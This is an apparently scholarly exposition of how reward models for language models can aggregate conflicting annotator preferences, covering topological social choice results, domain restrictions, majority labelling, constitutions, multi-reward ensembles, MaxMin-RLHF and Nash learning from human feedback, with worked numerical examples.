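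Annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. When two annotators disagreed at this boundary, their highlights overlapped substantially in 73.1% of cases, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. The annotators often seem to have noticed the same evidence but applied different thresholds for hate speech, so carelessness does not seem to explain most of these disputes.

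Muhumuza and colleagues trained three classifiers on the posts. The first learned only the majority label, the second learned the share of annotators who chose each label, and the third made a separate prediction for each annotator and averaged the results.

| Training method | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Average confidence in boundary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.710 |
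| Shares of annotators | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.648 |
| Separate annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.495 |

Neither alternative improved accuracy on disputed posts, but accuracy here means matching the majority label. When annotators split two to one, a classifier that accurately reflects their division cannot reliably predict which side won. The confidence figures are more informative, because they show that training on majority labels made the classifier overconfident on disputed posts. The study did not test reward models, and its authors only hypothesize that the findings extend to them.

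Topology doesn't force this loss of information when annotators differ mainly over how severe a post is, because their judgments then lie on a line segment, which is contractible. Averaging graded ratings would then be a Chichilnisky rule, and a small change in one annotator's rating would change the result only slightly. Majority labeling loses this continuity because it sorts judgments into categories before combining them. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing the categories with a graded scale of harm.

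## Which restrictions on preferences make a single reward possible, and do people satisfy them?

If people have enough in common, their whole preferences can be as easy to combine as graded ratings of harm. Economists call this kind of assumption a domain restriction. Chichilnisky (1991) states the underlying question in *Markets, Arbitrage and Social Choices*: "how much diversity can a society function with?"

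A restriction can rule out some preferences altogether, or it can let each person hold any preference but rule out some combinations of preferences within a group. The theorem about contractible spaces covers only the first kind of restriction, because it assumes that every combination of permitted preferences can occur.

### Agreeing on which qualities are good

If every annotator likes each quality of a response or is indifferent to it, their weights are never negative. Economists call such preferences monotone. The preference space is then a quarter of the circle with two qualities and an eighth of the surface of a ball with three, and both spaces are contractible. One of the many Chichilnisky rules on these spaces averages the annotators' weight vectors and rescales the result to length one. This works because weights that are never negative cannot cancel, so the average is never zero.

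With two qualities and an odd number of annotators, the median angle does even better. Lauwers notes that on the quarter-circle it satisfies Arrow's independence condition as well as anonymity, continuity and the Pareto principle. A comparison between two responses splits the quarter-circle at one angle at most, and the side with more annotators always contains the median annotator, who therefore agrees with the majority on every comparison.

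This advantage disappears with three qualities. Suppose three annotators care only about accuracy, clarity and brevity respectively, and three responses score as follows:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The annotators rank the responses ABC, CAB and BCA, so majority voting produces a Condorcet cycle even though nobody dislikes any of the qualities. Averaging the annotators' weights still produces a single reward, which gives all three responses the same score. Chichilnisky and Heal present contractibility as a generalisation of older conditions that were sufficient for majority voting to work. The example shows that contractibility guarantees a continuous rule but not a consistent majority.

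A single reward is possible even if annotators disagree about some qualities. If they all give accuracy a positive weight, for example, their possible directions form a half-sphere, which is contractible, whether or not they agree that formality is good. But when responses are equally accurate, their ranking depends only on the disputed qualities, and opposing views can cancel again.

The shared weight also has to be large enough to keep the group direction stable when a few people change their minds. Suppose 100 annotators each give accuracy a weight of 0.01, and 51 of them give length a weight of 1 while the other 49 give it −1. The weights add up to 1 for accuracy and 2 for length. If two of the 51 switch to −1, the total for length becomes −2 and the group direction turns by 127°. The rule is still continuous, but continuity is little help to a developer who expects a few people to change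 sides.

### An ideal in the middle

Someone with a linear preference always wants more of a quality or always wants less. Many people instead have an ideal amount in mind, such as about 300 words for an answer. A preference is single-peaked if it has one best point and options get worse in either direction away from it. One of the contractible families in Chichilnisky's 1991 reply consists of smooth preferences that have a single peak inside the set of options and level off nowhere else.

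Suppose an annotator's ideal length is a, and the reward for a response of length l is −(l − a)². Expanding the square gives

r(l) = 2a · l − l² − a².

The last term is a constant, so it doesn't affect any comparison. The reward is therefore linear in length and length squared, with weights 2a and −1. Everyone gives length squared the same negative weight, so all the directions lie in one half of the circle and cannot cancel.

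Annotators can appear to have opposite preferences when they differ only in degree. Suppose one annotator's ideal response is 100 words, another's is 500, and every response they see falls between those lengths. The first always chooses the shorter response and the second always chooses the longer one. A model whose only feature is length represents their preferences as exact opposites, while a model that also includes length squared can represent a compromise at 300 words. However, the developer would need ratings, or responses outside that range, to learn that each annotator has an ideal length rather than always preferring shorter or longer responses.

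The compromise still depends on the method. Averaging the two ideals gives 300 words. If the developer rescales each pair of weights to unit length before averaging, the group's ideal is about 173 words when words are counted in hundreds and about 268 when they are counted in thousands. All three rules are continuous, anonymous and unanimous.

Fang proved a similar result for rankings that may contain ties. If three or more answers have a fixed order, such as from shortest to longest, the single-peaked rankings form a contractible space. With a short, a medium and a long answer, single-peakedness excludes only the rankings that put the medium answer below both of the others. The nine remaining rankings form a line that runs from "short first, the others tied" to "long first, the others tied".

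For an odd number of annotators, Fang's rule picks the median position on this line. For an even number, it first adds an imaginary annotator who puts the medium answer first and ties the other two. For example, if there are two annotators and one ranks short above medium above long while the other ranks them in reverse, the group puts the medium answer first and ties the others. When an annotator turns a strict comparison into a tie, they move one place along the line and the median moves by at most one place, so the group never gains or reverses a strict comparison. Fang leaves open whether a suitable rule always exists for more than three answers.

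### Agreeing on the best and the worst

People's preferences can be combined if they share a scale, even if they disagree about almost everything else. In *Topological Complexity of Manifolds of Preferences* (Chichilnisky, 1986), the options fill a ball or a cube, and everyone agrees on the best option, the worst option, and a curve between them along which options steadily improve. Each person finds any given option exactly as good as one point on the curve. The group's score for an option is the average position of those points along the curve.

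A developer could imitate this with a numbered ladder of reference answers that all annotators rank in the same order. Each annotator would match a new response to the reference answer they consider equally good, and the developer would average the numbers of the matched answers. The winner can depend on how the ladder is numbered. Suppose two annotators place response A at 0.2 and 0.8, and both place response B at 0.49. A wins by 0.5 to 0.49, but if the developer replaces every number on the ladder with its square root, B wins by 0.70 to about 0.67.

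When people may disagree about the worst option, no Chichilnisky rule exists. Chichilnisky maps each preference to its worst option, which in this setting lies on the surface of the ball. A Chichilnisky rule for all these preferences would therefore give one for a sphere, where none exists.

Rankings can be aggregated continuously if everyone agrees on which answer is worst, or on which is best. Fang shows that the rankings with a fixed worst answer form a contractible space, because strict preferences in any of them can be turned into ties until all the other answers are tied above the worst one. The same holds for a fixed best answer. As before, Fang's rule for these rankings keeps few strict preferences when people disagree. If everyone puts D last, ABCD and CBAD give a three-way tie above D, so the only strict preferences left are those ranking the other answers above D, which everyone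 was required to hold.

*Topological Aggregation of Inequality Preorders* (Le Breton, Trannoy and Uriarte, 1985) applies the shared scale to a disagreement about values. Each person ranks the ways of dividing a fixed sum among three or more people by how equal the divisions are. Everyone agrees that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one makes a division more equal, unless the two just swap positions, but they may disagree about other comparisons. The shared scale starts at perfect equality and ends with one person holding everything. Along it, that person's share grows while the others split the rest equally.

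Suppose three people hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the sum. Someone who measures inequality by the Gini index, which adds up the differences between people's shares, finds this as unequal as one person holding 66.7% and the others splitting the rest equally. For someone who uses the variance, the equivalent figure is 62.4%. A group with two supporters of the Gini index and one of the variance would average its members' three figures to get 65.2%, and would rank all divisions by averages calculated this way.

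Le Breton and colleagues point out that infinitely many rules satisfy the axioms here, and that these rules rank the divisions differently from one another. They had shown earlier that no rule satisfies Arrow's conditions for the same opinions, so this much agreement makes Chichilnisky's axioms compatible but not Arrow's. They don't claim that any real population agrees on the principle of transfers. They accept Amartya Sen's view that the difficulty is in arriving at such judgments rather than in combining them.

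### Is contractibility a form of agreement?

In these examples people share something specific, such as a good quality, a scale or a worst answer. Lauwers reports that Heal (1983) interpreted contractibility in general as limited agreement, in *Contractibility and public decision-making*. If we remove one direction from the circle, the remaining set is contractible, and people agree on not moving in the removed direction.

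Lauwers doubts that this reading extends to every contractible space, and gives a spiral as an example. A spiral is contractible because one can unwind it into a straight line, but it may pass through every direction around its centre, and the people along it have nothing obvious in common. A contraction only has to be continuous, so its route may have no meaning for the people involved.

Even with one direction removed from the circle, people may agree on very little, because groups can still prefer opposite directions. The useful restrictions are stronger than contractibility and keep people's directions close enough together for a particular rule, such as averaging, to work well.

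### Restricting the combinations

A developer may be unwilling to forbid any individual preference but still expect some agreement within each group of annotators. Suppose that for every group there is some vector u with which all the members' directions v₁, …, vₙ have a positive component. The vector may differ from one group to another, so nobody's preference is ruled out in advance. Then

u · (v₁ + … + vₙ) = u · v₁ + … + u · vₙ > 0.

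The sum of the directions therefore cannot be zero, so we can always rescale it to length one. It follows from the definitions that the resulting rule is continuous wherever the condition holds, and that it is anonymous and unanimous for the same reasons as the ordinary average. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because its proof relies on combinations of preferences that the condition excludes. With two annotators, for example, the proof involves moving one annotator's direction ahead of the other's, so that at some point the two are exactly opposite.

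On the circle, the condition is that all the annotators fit within an arc of less than 180°. By Gordan's theorem in linear algebra, either a common vector exists, or we can give the annotators nonnegative weights, not all zero, so that their weighted directions cancel. If no common vector exists, recruiting more people of some types and fewer of others could bring the developer as close as we like to a complete tie, but no change in the proportions can produce a tie if one does exist.

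The result is more stable when annotators agree more closely. If every annotator's arrow is within 60° of a common direction, the average arrow has a length of at least 0.5. If each annotator's arrow then turns by at most 3°, the group direction turns by at most about 6°.

The rescaled average fails only at exact ties, so excluding only those ties would also make it continuous. But groups could still be arbitrarily close to a tie, like the 51 annotators at 0° and 49 at 180° whose group direction turned by 90° when two people moved. Requiring a minimum mean resultant length is more practical. A minimum of 0.5 gives the same stability as the 60° limit and allows some annotators to have directly opposite preferences. For example, ninety annotators at 0° and ten at 180° have no common vector, but their mean resultant length is 0.8.

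Agreement between each pair of groups is not enough. Chichilnisky's work on markets includes a theorem that convex sets all have a point in common exactly when every selection of them has a contractible union. Suppose a developer recruits in three countries, where annotators' directions range from 0° to 150°, from 120° to 270°, and from 240° through 0° to 30°. Any two countries share some directions, and the annotators within each country have a common vector, but the three ranges together cover the whole circle, which is not contractible.

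Chichilnisky applies the theorem to trade, where her condition is much stricter than a developer needs. She assigns each trader a set of price directions and proves that a competitive equilibrium exists exactly when these sets overlap. If a trader's preference is linear, the set contains only the direction of that preference. Two traders whose linear preferences differ by 10° therefore fail this condition, although averaging can combine the preferences of two annotators who differ by the same amount.

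### What is known about annotators

For reward models, the question is whether people disagree about how much each quality matters or about whether it is good at all. The direct test is to fit separate weights to each annotator's choices and check whether a common vector exists. This needs many labels per person, because noisy estimates can have the wrong sign. If a hundred annotators all like formality, but each one's true weight on it is only one standard error above zero, about 16 of them will appear to dislike it.

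In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for directions of preference in a large dataset without identifying annotators. For each of about 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by a GPT model, they subtracted the rejected response's embedding from the preferred response's. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences varied most, and used each direction as a separate linear reward.

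Different components did well on different qualities. With embeddings from a small reward model, a single reward trained on all the data picked the right response in 50.6% of test comparisons about user-friendliness and 69.0% of those about humour. The best of the first 100 components for each quality scored 79.8% and 96.4%. Luo and colleagues then combined the 100 components, setting their weights from five example comparisons per quality. Average accuracy over five qualities rose from 71.4% for the single reward to 90.0%. Random directions combined in the same way reached 84.8%, so much of the gain came from adapting to the examples rather than from the particular components.

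The study supports the view that one reward cannot serve every purpose. It also reports that the weights suited to scientific rigour correlate negatively with those suited to storytelling (−0.35) and general chat (−0.46). But these correlations are between the qualities tested, not between people, and the same person may want rigour in a physics answer and good storytelling in a bedtime story.

The components also can't show whether annotators disagree about whether a quality makes a response better or worse. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a component and its exact opposite fit equally well. The analysis also uses each difference only in a product with itself, and reversing a label changes the sign of the difference but not that product. Labels therefore affect the components only through the overall average, which the method subtracts. As a result, the components mostly describe how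 the responses vary and contain very little information about who prefers what.

Studies that track annotators give some indirect evidence of agreement about harm. The disputes over hateful posts in the study by Muhumuza and colleagues, and the gap between men's and women's toxicity ratings in the study by Ali and colleagues, look like differences of degree. But a toxicity rating measures how toxic people think a response is, not how much they want a model to avoid toxicity. Two people could give a crude joke the same rating even if one finds it funny and the other wants it removed.

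Sign disagreements seem most likely over style and contested values, where people may want opposite things from the same answer. Neither the component analysis nor these ratings show how often these disagreements occur. A developer has no good reason to assume that annotators share a common vector, so they should check whether it holds for their particular pool of annotators and the qualities being rated.

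### Can discussion create the agreement?

If people don't already agree enough, discussion might bring them closer. *Two Concepts of Agreement* (List, 2002) examines how substantive agreement and meta-level agreement could each offer a way out of the impossibility results. Annotators agree substantively when they want the same response. They agree only at a meta-level if, for example, they all accept that answers range from cautious to blunt but favour different points on that range. Their preferences could then be single-peaked.

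Single-peakedness is a weaker requirement than full consensus. *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (Ottonelli and Porello, 2012) describes critics who consider full consensus too demanding and hostile to pluralism, and who point to single-peakedness instead. But single-peakedness also excludes some reasonable views. Suppose three answers, ordered from least to most generous, advise someone to refuse a relative money, lend it, or give it. An annotator may think that a refusal is honest and a gift is generous, but that a loan will damage the relationship. Ranking the middle answer last violates single-peakedness on this ordering, even though the annotator has understood the question.

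These arguments are conceptual, so a developer can't learn from them how often discussion makes preferences single-peaked. Agreement on one scale would also be less useful for responses that differ in many ways, because annotators could agree on how blunt each answer is and still disagree about whether formality is good.

### People outside the restriction

The main objection to restricting individual preferences is that some people hold the excluded ones. A theorem that assumes everyone likes longer answers does not cover an annotator who doesn't. The developer then has to discard that person's labels, alter them or give up the assumption.

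Altering labels can reverse the result. Suppose 30 annotators give length a weight of 1 and 70 give it −1, so the average is −0.4. A developer who is sure that length is good might treat the negative weights as errors and set them to zero. The altered data satisfy the restriction, but the average becomes +0.3, so the reward model now favours long answers although 70% of the annotators wanted short ones.

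Annotation guidelines can have the same effect less visibly. If they tell people to choose the more detailed answer, almost everyone's labels will show a positive weight on detail. The labels become easier to combine, but the annotators who prefer brief answers still prefer them. The developer has combined judgments about which answer is more detailed and learned little about whether people want detail.

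Some exclusions are reasonable. If the task is to check arithmetic, a label that favours the wrong sum is a mistake, and the developer can confirm this by asking the annotator again. But an annotator who always picks the shorter answer, and can explain why, is expressing a preference. The objection to excluding labels is therefore strongest for questions without a correct answer, where a restriction may remove the disagreement that the developer set out to represent.

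Restricting combinations of preferences avoids part of this problem. Each annotator may hold any preference, and the developer measures agreement after collecting the labels. With a minimum mean resultant length of 0.5, a group with 90 annotators at 0° and 10 at 180° passes, and the ten dissenters still reduce the length of the average from 1 to 0.8. A group split 60 to 40 has a length of only 0.2 and fails. The rule then gives no group preference, even though all 100 annotators answered honestly, and the developer has to decide what to do.

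## What is gained and lost by giving up an axiom or the single reward?

When annotators are too divided for any acceptable restriction to hold, a developer can give up continuity, anonymity or unanimity, or stop requiring a single reward. Giving up one axiom is enough because any two of them are compatible. Developers already do something close to each of these in training, often for other reasons.

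### Majority labels

Developers who train on majority labels give up continuity and replace the Borda order with Copeland's, which ranks options by their number of majority wins. This can correct a fault in the Borda order. In the earlier example, where 60% of annotators value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, B has the highest Borda score. But a majority prefers A to both B and C, so Copeland's rule puts A first, as the average reward does.

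The drawback is clear if A's supporters fall from 51% to 49%. A then loses both contests instead of winning both, and drops from first place to last, even though its average reward of 4.9 is still the highest. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 on the scores, A's fitted score falls from 1.76 to −1.76, whereas fitting the actual shares with the same penalty would lower it by only about 0.05.

In a Condorcet cycle of three responses, each response wins once, so Copeland's rule ties them however lopsided the votes are.

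*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes smooth substitutes for Copeland's rule that approach it as the smoothing decreases. For example, a response with a share p of the votes in a contest could receive σ(κ(p − ½)) of a win, where σ is the logistic function. With κ = 20, a 51% majority receives 0.55 of a win and a 70% majority receives 0.98. Any fixed κ restores continuity, but the rule then follows narrow majorities only approximately. Raising κ makes it follow them more closely but brings back a near-jump at p = ½.

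### Weighting and selecting annotators

Developers give up anonymity when they weight annotators differently or use labels only from people they chose. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest two reasons for unequal weights. Some evaluators have more experience or better ratings, and some influence one another, so their judgments are not independent.

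Weights can also correct an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators live in one country and 20 in another, but the system will serve equal numbers of users in each. Weighting each annotator in the first country by 0.625 and each in the second by 2.5 gives the two countries equal influence. This unequal treatment of annotators lets the rule represent users equally, but it makes the result less precise. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the result is as noisy as one from 64 equally weighted annotators.

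Conitzer and colleagues also propose training a model to predict any evaluator's ratings from their characteristics. The developer would generate characteristics for a representative sample of everyone the system affects, predict the ratings for that sample, and combine them. This makes the weighting explicit, but it relies on predictions about people who gave no feedback.

When the group preference has to be a direction, unequal weights rarely restore continuity. If each annotator's arrow has a fixed positive weight, some combination of directions makes the weighted sum zero, a tie that leaves the group with no direction, unless one weight exceeds all the others combined. This is because line segments can form a closed polygon exactly when none is longer than the rest combined. If 99 annotators each have a weight of 1, the hundredth needs a weight above 99 to rule out ties. With a weight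 of 100, that person keeps the group direction within about 82° of their own, whatever the others want. A developer who weights annotators by expertise can therefore avoid every tie only by making one expert dominant.

### Written principles

A target that no annotator can change is continuous and anonymous, but it violates unanimity because it stays the same even if everyone prefers something else. Constitutional AI comes close to using such a target. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. They then give a language model a prompt, two responses and some of the principles, and use its probability of choosing each response as a training label for the reward model.

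Fixed principles help when annotators share a mistake. If everyone prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a principle that favours accuracy can overrule them. But principles can also overrule a preference that everyone holds for good reasons, so it matters who writes them. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the developers of constitutional AI wrote their first constitution "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself produced by aggregating views about principles, and that someone must use discretion when the principles conflict.

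Asking the public to write the constitution moves the aggregation problem to an earlier stage, where it may be easier. If people accept the same principles and disagree only about how much weight each deserves, none of their weights are negative, so they can be averaged, as with qualities that everyone likes. But if some people want the model to do the opposite of what a principle says, positive and negative weights can again cancel out.

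### Recording everyone's preference

A developer can keep all three axioms by changing what the rule returns. Instead of one preference, it can return the share of people who hold each preference:

F(p₁, …, pₙ) = (δ(p₁) + … + δ(pₙ))/n,

where δ(p) is the distribution in which everyone holds p. The following argument is a derivation from the definitions.

The rule is anonymous because the order of the terms doesn't matter, and unanimous in the sense that F(p, …, p) = δ(p). It is also continuous if we measure the distance between two distributions by how far the average person has to move to turn one into the other. If everyone's preference moves by less than ε, so does the distribution. In the earlier example with 51 annotators at 0° and 49 at 180°, moving two annotators from 0° to 90° turned the average direction by 90°. The distribution moves by only 1.8°, because 2% of the annotators moved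 by 90°.

This works for any preference space P, including the circle, because a mixture of two distributions is another distribution. The distributions over P therefore form a convex set, which is contractible and so has no holes even if P does. Extending the circle to a disc also removes the hole, but a point in the disc keeps less information than a distribution. A population split evenly between 0° and 180° and one split evenly between 90° and 270° have different distributions, but both average to the disc's centre.

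The problem returns if the developer must reduce the distribution to one member of P. Suppose a continuous map c did this for every distribution and sent δ(p) back to p. Then c(F(p₁, …, pₙ)) would be a Chichilnisky rule on P, which is impossible on a circle or sphere. Learning the full distribution first therefore doesn't avoid the impossibility if the developer then trains on a single direction taken from it. The reduction must either be discontinuous somewhere or change a preference that everyone shares.

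The developer can avoid this step by sampling a preference from the distribution for each conversation, so that each preference's chance of guiding the answer changes continuously with its share. Conitzer and colleagues note that language models already randomize their responses, and that always giving the same answer to a controversial question leaves out considerations on one side. But if 1% of annotators prefer dangerous advice, about 1% of the answers will follow that preference.

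### Learning several rewards

The simplest way to record disagreement is to give each response a distribution of scores instead of one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this method, called distributional preference learning. An and Du report that it can detect when annotators' hidden contexts affect their comparisons, and that using this information can make a model less vulnerable to some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training).

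Separate score distributions for each response do not show which annotators gave which scores. Suppose half the annotators score A at 10 and the other half score it at 0, and the same is true of B. The same half may like both responses, or each half may like a different one. In the first case, half the annotators dislike both responses, while in the second, a mixture of A and B gives every annotator some of what they like.

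An ensemble of complete reward functions keeps these links. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes an ensemble in which, for every pair of responses, the share of reward functions that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The developer then fine-tunes a separate language model on each reward. The method doesn't need annotators' identities or groups. For three annotators with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, no single reward reproduces the majority preference on every pair, but three equally weighted rewards exactly match the annotators' shares on every pair.

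Matching the shares does not always identify the population. Every pair splits evenly if half of annotators rank the responses ABC and half CBA, but also if half rank them BAC and half CAB. B is everyone's second choice in the first population, and A is in the second, so a calibrated ensemble could represent the wrong compromise. Halpern and colleagues report that, in models with linear rewards, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the distribution of preferences under mild conditions.

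A developer who knows more about the annotators can group them by demographic characteristics or by similar choices and fit a reward to each group. This reduces disagreement within each group but doesn't remove it, so each group's preferences still have to be aggregated. If the groups are based on people's choices, changing one label can also move someone into a different group.

Fitting a reward to each user goes further. Halpern and colleagues explain that these methods estimate only each user's weights on shared reward components, because most users supply few labels. Luo and colleagues adapted their components to a new quality with very little data, but did not test this on individual people.

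A model that matches a single user's preferences involves no aggregation, so the impossibility does not apply. But Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. They also describe other uses for a set of rewards, such as showing several answers side by side or writing a consensus statement.

### Maximising the worst-off group's reward

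A developer can also use group rewards to train one model that protects minorities. In MaxMin-RLHF, a method by Chakraborty and colleagues, the developer fits a reward for each group and trains the policy to make the lowest group reward as high as possible. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, cite it as a way to account for minority opinion. Suppose there are two groups and three possible responses:

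| Response | Reward for the 90% group | Reward for the 10% group | Average per person | Lowest group reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Maximising the average reward selects A, while maximising the lowest group reward selects C. An even mixture of A and B would give each group only 0.5.

If the groups are fixed, the usual penalty for drifting from the original model makes the best policy unique and continuous in the rewards, because the lowest of the group averages is a concave function of the policy and subtracting the penalty makes it strictly concave. The result can still jump when the groups change. C remains the best response even if the smaller group shrinks to one person, but the choice switches to A when that person leaves. The developer's decision about which people count as a group can therefore matter more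 than how many people are in each group.

The method also has to compare how well off different groups are, which Bradley–Terry rewards do not allow. Adding 0.5 to all the smaller group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but it changes the best policy from always producing C to an even mixture of A and C, whose lowest group reward is 0.8.

### Nash learning

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) does without reward functions altogether. The developer trains a preference model, a network that takes two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. This model defines a game between two policies. Each produces a response to the same prompt, and the first policy's payoff is the share who prefer its response. The developer looks for the policy with the best guaranteed payoff:

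π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

At this Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its policy. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers approach this equilibrium in practice by training a policy against its own earlier versions.

In the earlier cycle, 64% prefer A to B, 64% prefer B to C and 55% prefer C to A. Each response's equilibrium probability in a three-way cycle is proportional to the majority margin between the other two, so the equilibrium policy produces A and C 42.4% of the time each and B 15.2% of the time. No other policy can beat it on average. But the fitted reward ranks C last because C has the lowest Borda score.

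Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no two responses are tied, the policy from Nash learning without a penalty always produces one response if that response beats every other by majority. Otherwise the policy mixes several responses. If there are only two responses and 51% of annotators prefer A, the policy always produces A and never the response the other 49% prefer.

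Liu and colleagues argue that such a winner is rare. In their model, annotators draw rankings at random from a shared distribution that favours some responses over others by a bounded amount. As the number of responses n grows, the chance that one beats all the others approaches zero, falling roughly as 1/√n with three annotators. The bound stays fixed as n grows, so more and more responses compete closely for first place. This assumption is plausible for many paraphrases of equally good answers but not for a list with one clearly best answer, so the theorem doesn't show how often a Nash policy would mix genuinely different views.

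### What the penalty changes

Developers also penalise each policy for drifting from the original model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives two reasons. The preference model is more accurate for responses like those in its training data, and the original policy may be known to be safe. The paper also proves that the game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the penalty makes the game's value strictly concave in one policy and strictly convex in the other. If one side had two best policies, a mixture of them would do strictly better than either, which is a contradiction.

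The penalty also makes the equilibrium continuous. Koriyama and Liang (2026) proved in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that the policy changes by at most a constant times the largest change in any pairwise payoff. The constant depends on how far the payoffs are from being differences between scores. They measure payoffs relative to the penalty, so the same change in opinion has a larger effect when the penalty is weak.

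If the original model produces responses A and B equally often and a share p prefers A, the equilibrium policy produces A with probability σ((p − ½)/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty. As p moves from 51% to 49%, this probability falls from 73% to 27% when τ = 0.01, and from 99.995% to 0.005% when τ = 0.001. The rule is continuous in both cases, but at the smaller τ it behaves almost like a majority vote.

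Koriyama and Liang also show that if every payoff is a difference between two scores, the Nash learning equilibrium is the policy that RLHF would produce from those scores. Nash learning therefore satisfies a form of unanimity if the developer uses the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) as the payoff. When all annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same reward, the log-odds equal the reward gaps, so the equilibrium is the policy that fits everyone's reward. If the payoff is the share p itself, the equilibrium only approximates that policy.

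When the payoffs are close to differences between scores, the first round of a natural training procedure reproduces the RLHF policy, and the second makes most of the correction for the remaining disagreement. Koriyama and Liang tested their approximation in a simulation with 20 responses, and it accurately predicted how the Nash policy differed from the RLHF policy. They did not train a language model.

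Nash learning also reaches the limit described earlier on what any method can guarantee about average reward from one comparison per annotator. Halpern and colleagues report that when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the consistency η is large, the best achievable average reward is at most about η/2 times that of the Nash policy. The worst-case ratio for reward modelling without a penalty is at least about twice as large. The guarantee for Nash learning also holds with a penalty, if we compare the policy only with others that stay as close to the original model. These are worst cases, so reward modelling may still do as well or better on typical data.

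### Smith consistency and preference matching

The Smith set is the smallest group of responses that all beat every response outside the group by majority. A method is Smith consistent if it only ever produces responses from this set. Liu and colleagues proved that Nash learning has this property when there is no penalty and no pair is tied. Shi and colleagues then asked which other payoffs would work if the developer replaced each share p with Ψ(p). For functions that are continuous at ½, they proved that the method is Smith consistent exactly when

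Ψ(p) + Ψ(1 − p) = 2Ψ(½) for every p, and Ψ(p) < Ψ(½) whenever p < ½.

The first condition makes the game symmetric, and the second makes losing a majority vote worse than a tie. Both p and its log-odds satisfy them, so the exact payoff matters little. But the probabilities a preference model gives for response A beating response B and for B beating A must add up to 1. Shi and colleagues warn that several models in use do not guarantee this.

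Smith consistency conflicts with continuity. With two responses, A and B, it requires the policy always to produce A when more than 50% of people prefer A and always to produce B when less than 50% do, so the policy jumps at 50%. The penalty for departing from the original model removes this jump, but it also leaves some probability on every response that the original model could produce, so the policy is only approximately Smith consistent.

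Some developers may instead want the policy to reflect how many people hold each preference. Under preference matching, if A and B are the only responses and 70% of annotators prefer A, the policy produces A 70% of the time. In general, when a Bradley–Terry reward r describes the population's preferences, the target probability of each response y is proportional to exp(r(y)). Without a penalty, Nash learning misses this target because it gives all the probability to the response with the highest reward, which beats all the others.

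Shi and colleagues proved that changing the payoff cannot fix this under three assumptions: the payoff for two different responses is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, this function is the same for every pair and every number of responses, and a response always gets the same payoff against itself. No payoff that meets these conditions makes the target the only equilibrium for every possible target. A suitable game does exist if the payoffs may depend on the number of responses, n, but for a language model n is enormous and unknown.

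The theorem concerns games without a penalty. Koriyama and Liang's result gives exactly the target probabilities when the payoffs are log-odds, the penalty has weight 1 and the original model produces all the responses equally often. Ordinary RLHF also reaches the target in this case, as it did in the lending example with β = 1. Shi and colleagues note that Xiao and colleagues achieved preference matching by modifying the RLHF objective. A developer can therefore get proportional answers without giving up the single reward.

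### The case for one reward

A single reward is much simpler to learn and use. For 1,000 responses, it needs 1,000 scores, while a table of pairwise preferences needs 499,500 entries. An ensemble of ten rewards may require ten fine-tuned models, and splitting annotators into ten equal groups leaves each reward with a tenth of the data. Koriyama and Liang explain that each round of Nash learning typically needs an extra penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy if the final policy is to converge quickly. The developer then has to sample from a blend of two models' distributions, which is hard to do exactly.

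Liu and colleagues object that no reward can reproduce a majority cycle, and they prove that cycles become almost certain in their model as the number of responses grows. The objection matters less to a developer who isn't trying to follow every majority, and they do not show that the cycles involve good responses or large majorities.

One reward is also easier to audit. An auditor can score a list of test responses and check whether a response that all annotators prefer to another ever gets the lower score. With several rewards, the auditor has to repeat the test for each one and examine how the system chooses between them. If that choice depends on a user's inferred preferences, people outside the company may not know which reward applied to a particular answer. An and Du list a related open problem, how to let people see and contest the choice of axioms and weights behind any learned rule.

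A shared reward also treats users equally in one respect, because two people who send the same prompt get answers from the same distribution. This matters when they ask whether two medicines are safe together, since the answer should not depend on their politics or on which annotator was drawn at random. This equality matters less for questions of taste. If 70% of users want formal answers and 30% want casual ones, a shared model that is always formal gives only the first group what it wants.

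Conitzer and colleagues warn that separate systems may also divide people unnecessarily, and that AI systems with different goals may come into conflict when they interact. Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. Their example is a system that the US federal government adopts for all its citizens, where using two systems would amount to splitting the country in two. A developer can record the full distribution of citizens' preferences for such a system, but must then turn it into one policy for everyone.

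## How can value conflict be measured?

Whether using several rewards is worthwhile depends on how much annotators disagree, and in what way. Annotators are opposed when they want opposite things, such as longer and shorter answers, and this weakens the group's preference. Their majorities are cyclic when one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. No reward can agree with every majority in such a Condorcet cycle. Complete opposition need not produce a cycle, and the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB produce one although no two of them are exact opposites.

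### Why pooled labels hide opposition

If a population is split into two equally large camps with exactly opposite rewards, its pooled preference is 50% on every pair, however strongly the camps feel. A population that is indifferent between all the options also has a pooled preference of 50% on every pair, so a reward model cannot distinguish the two populations.

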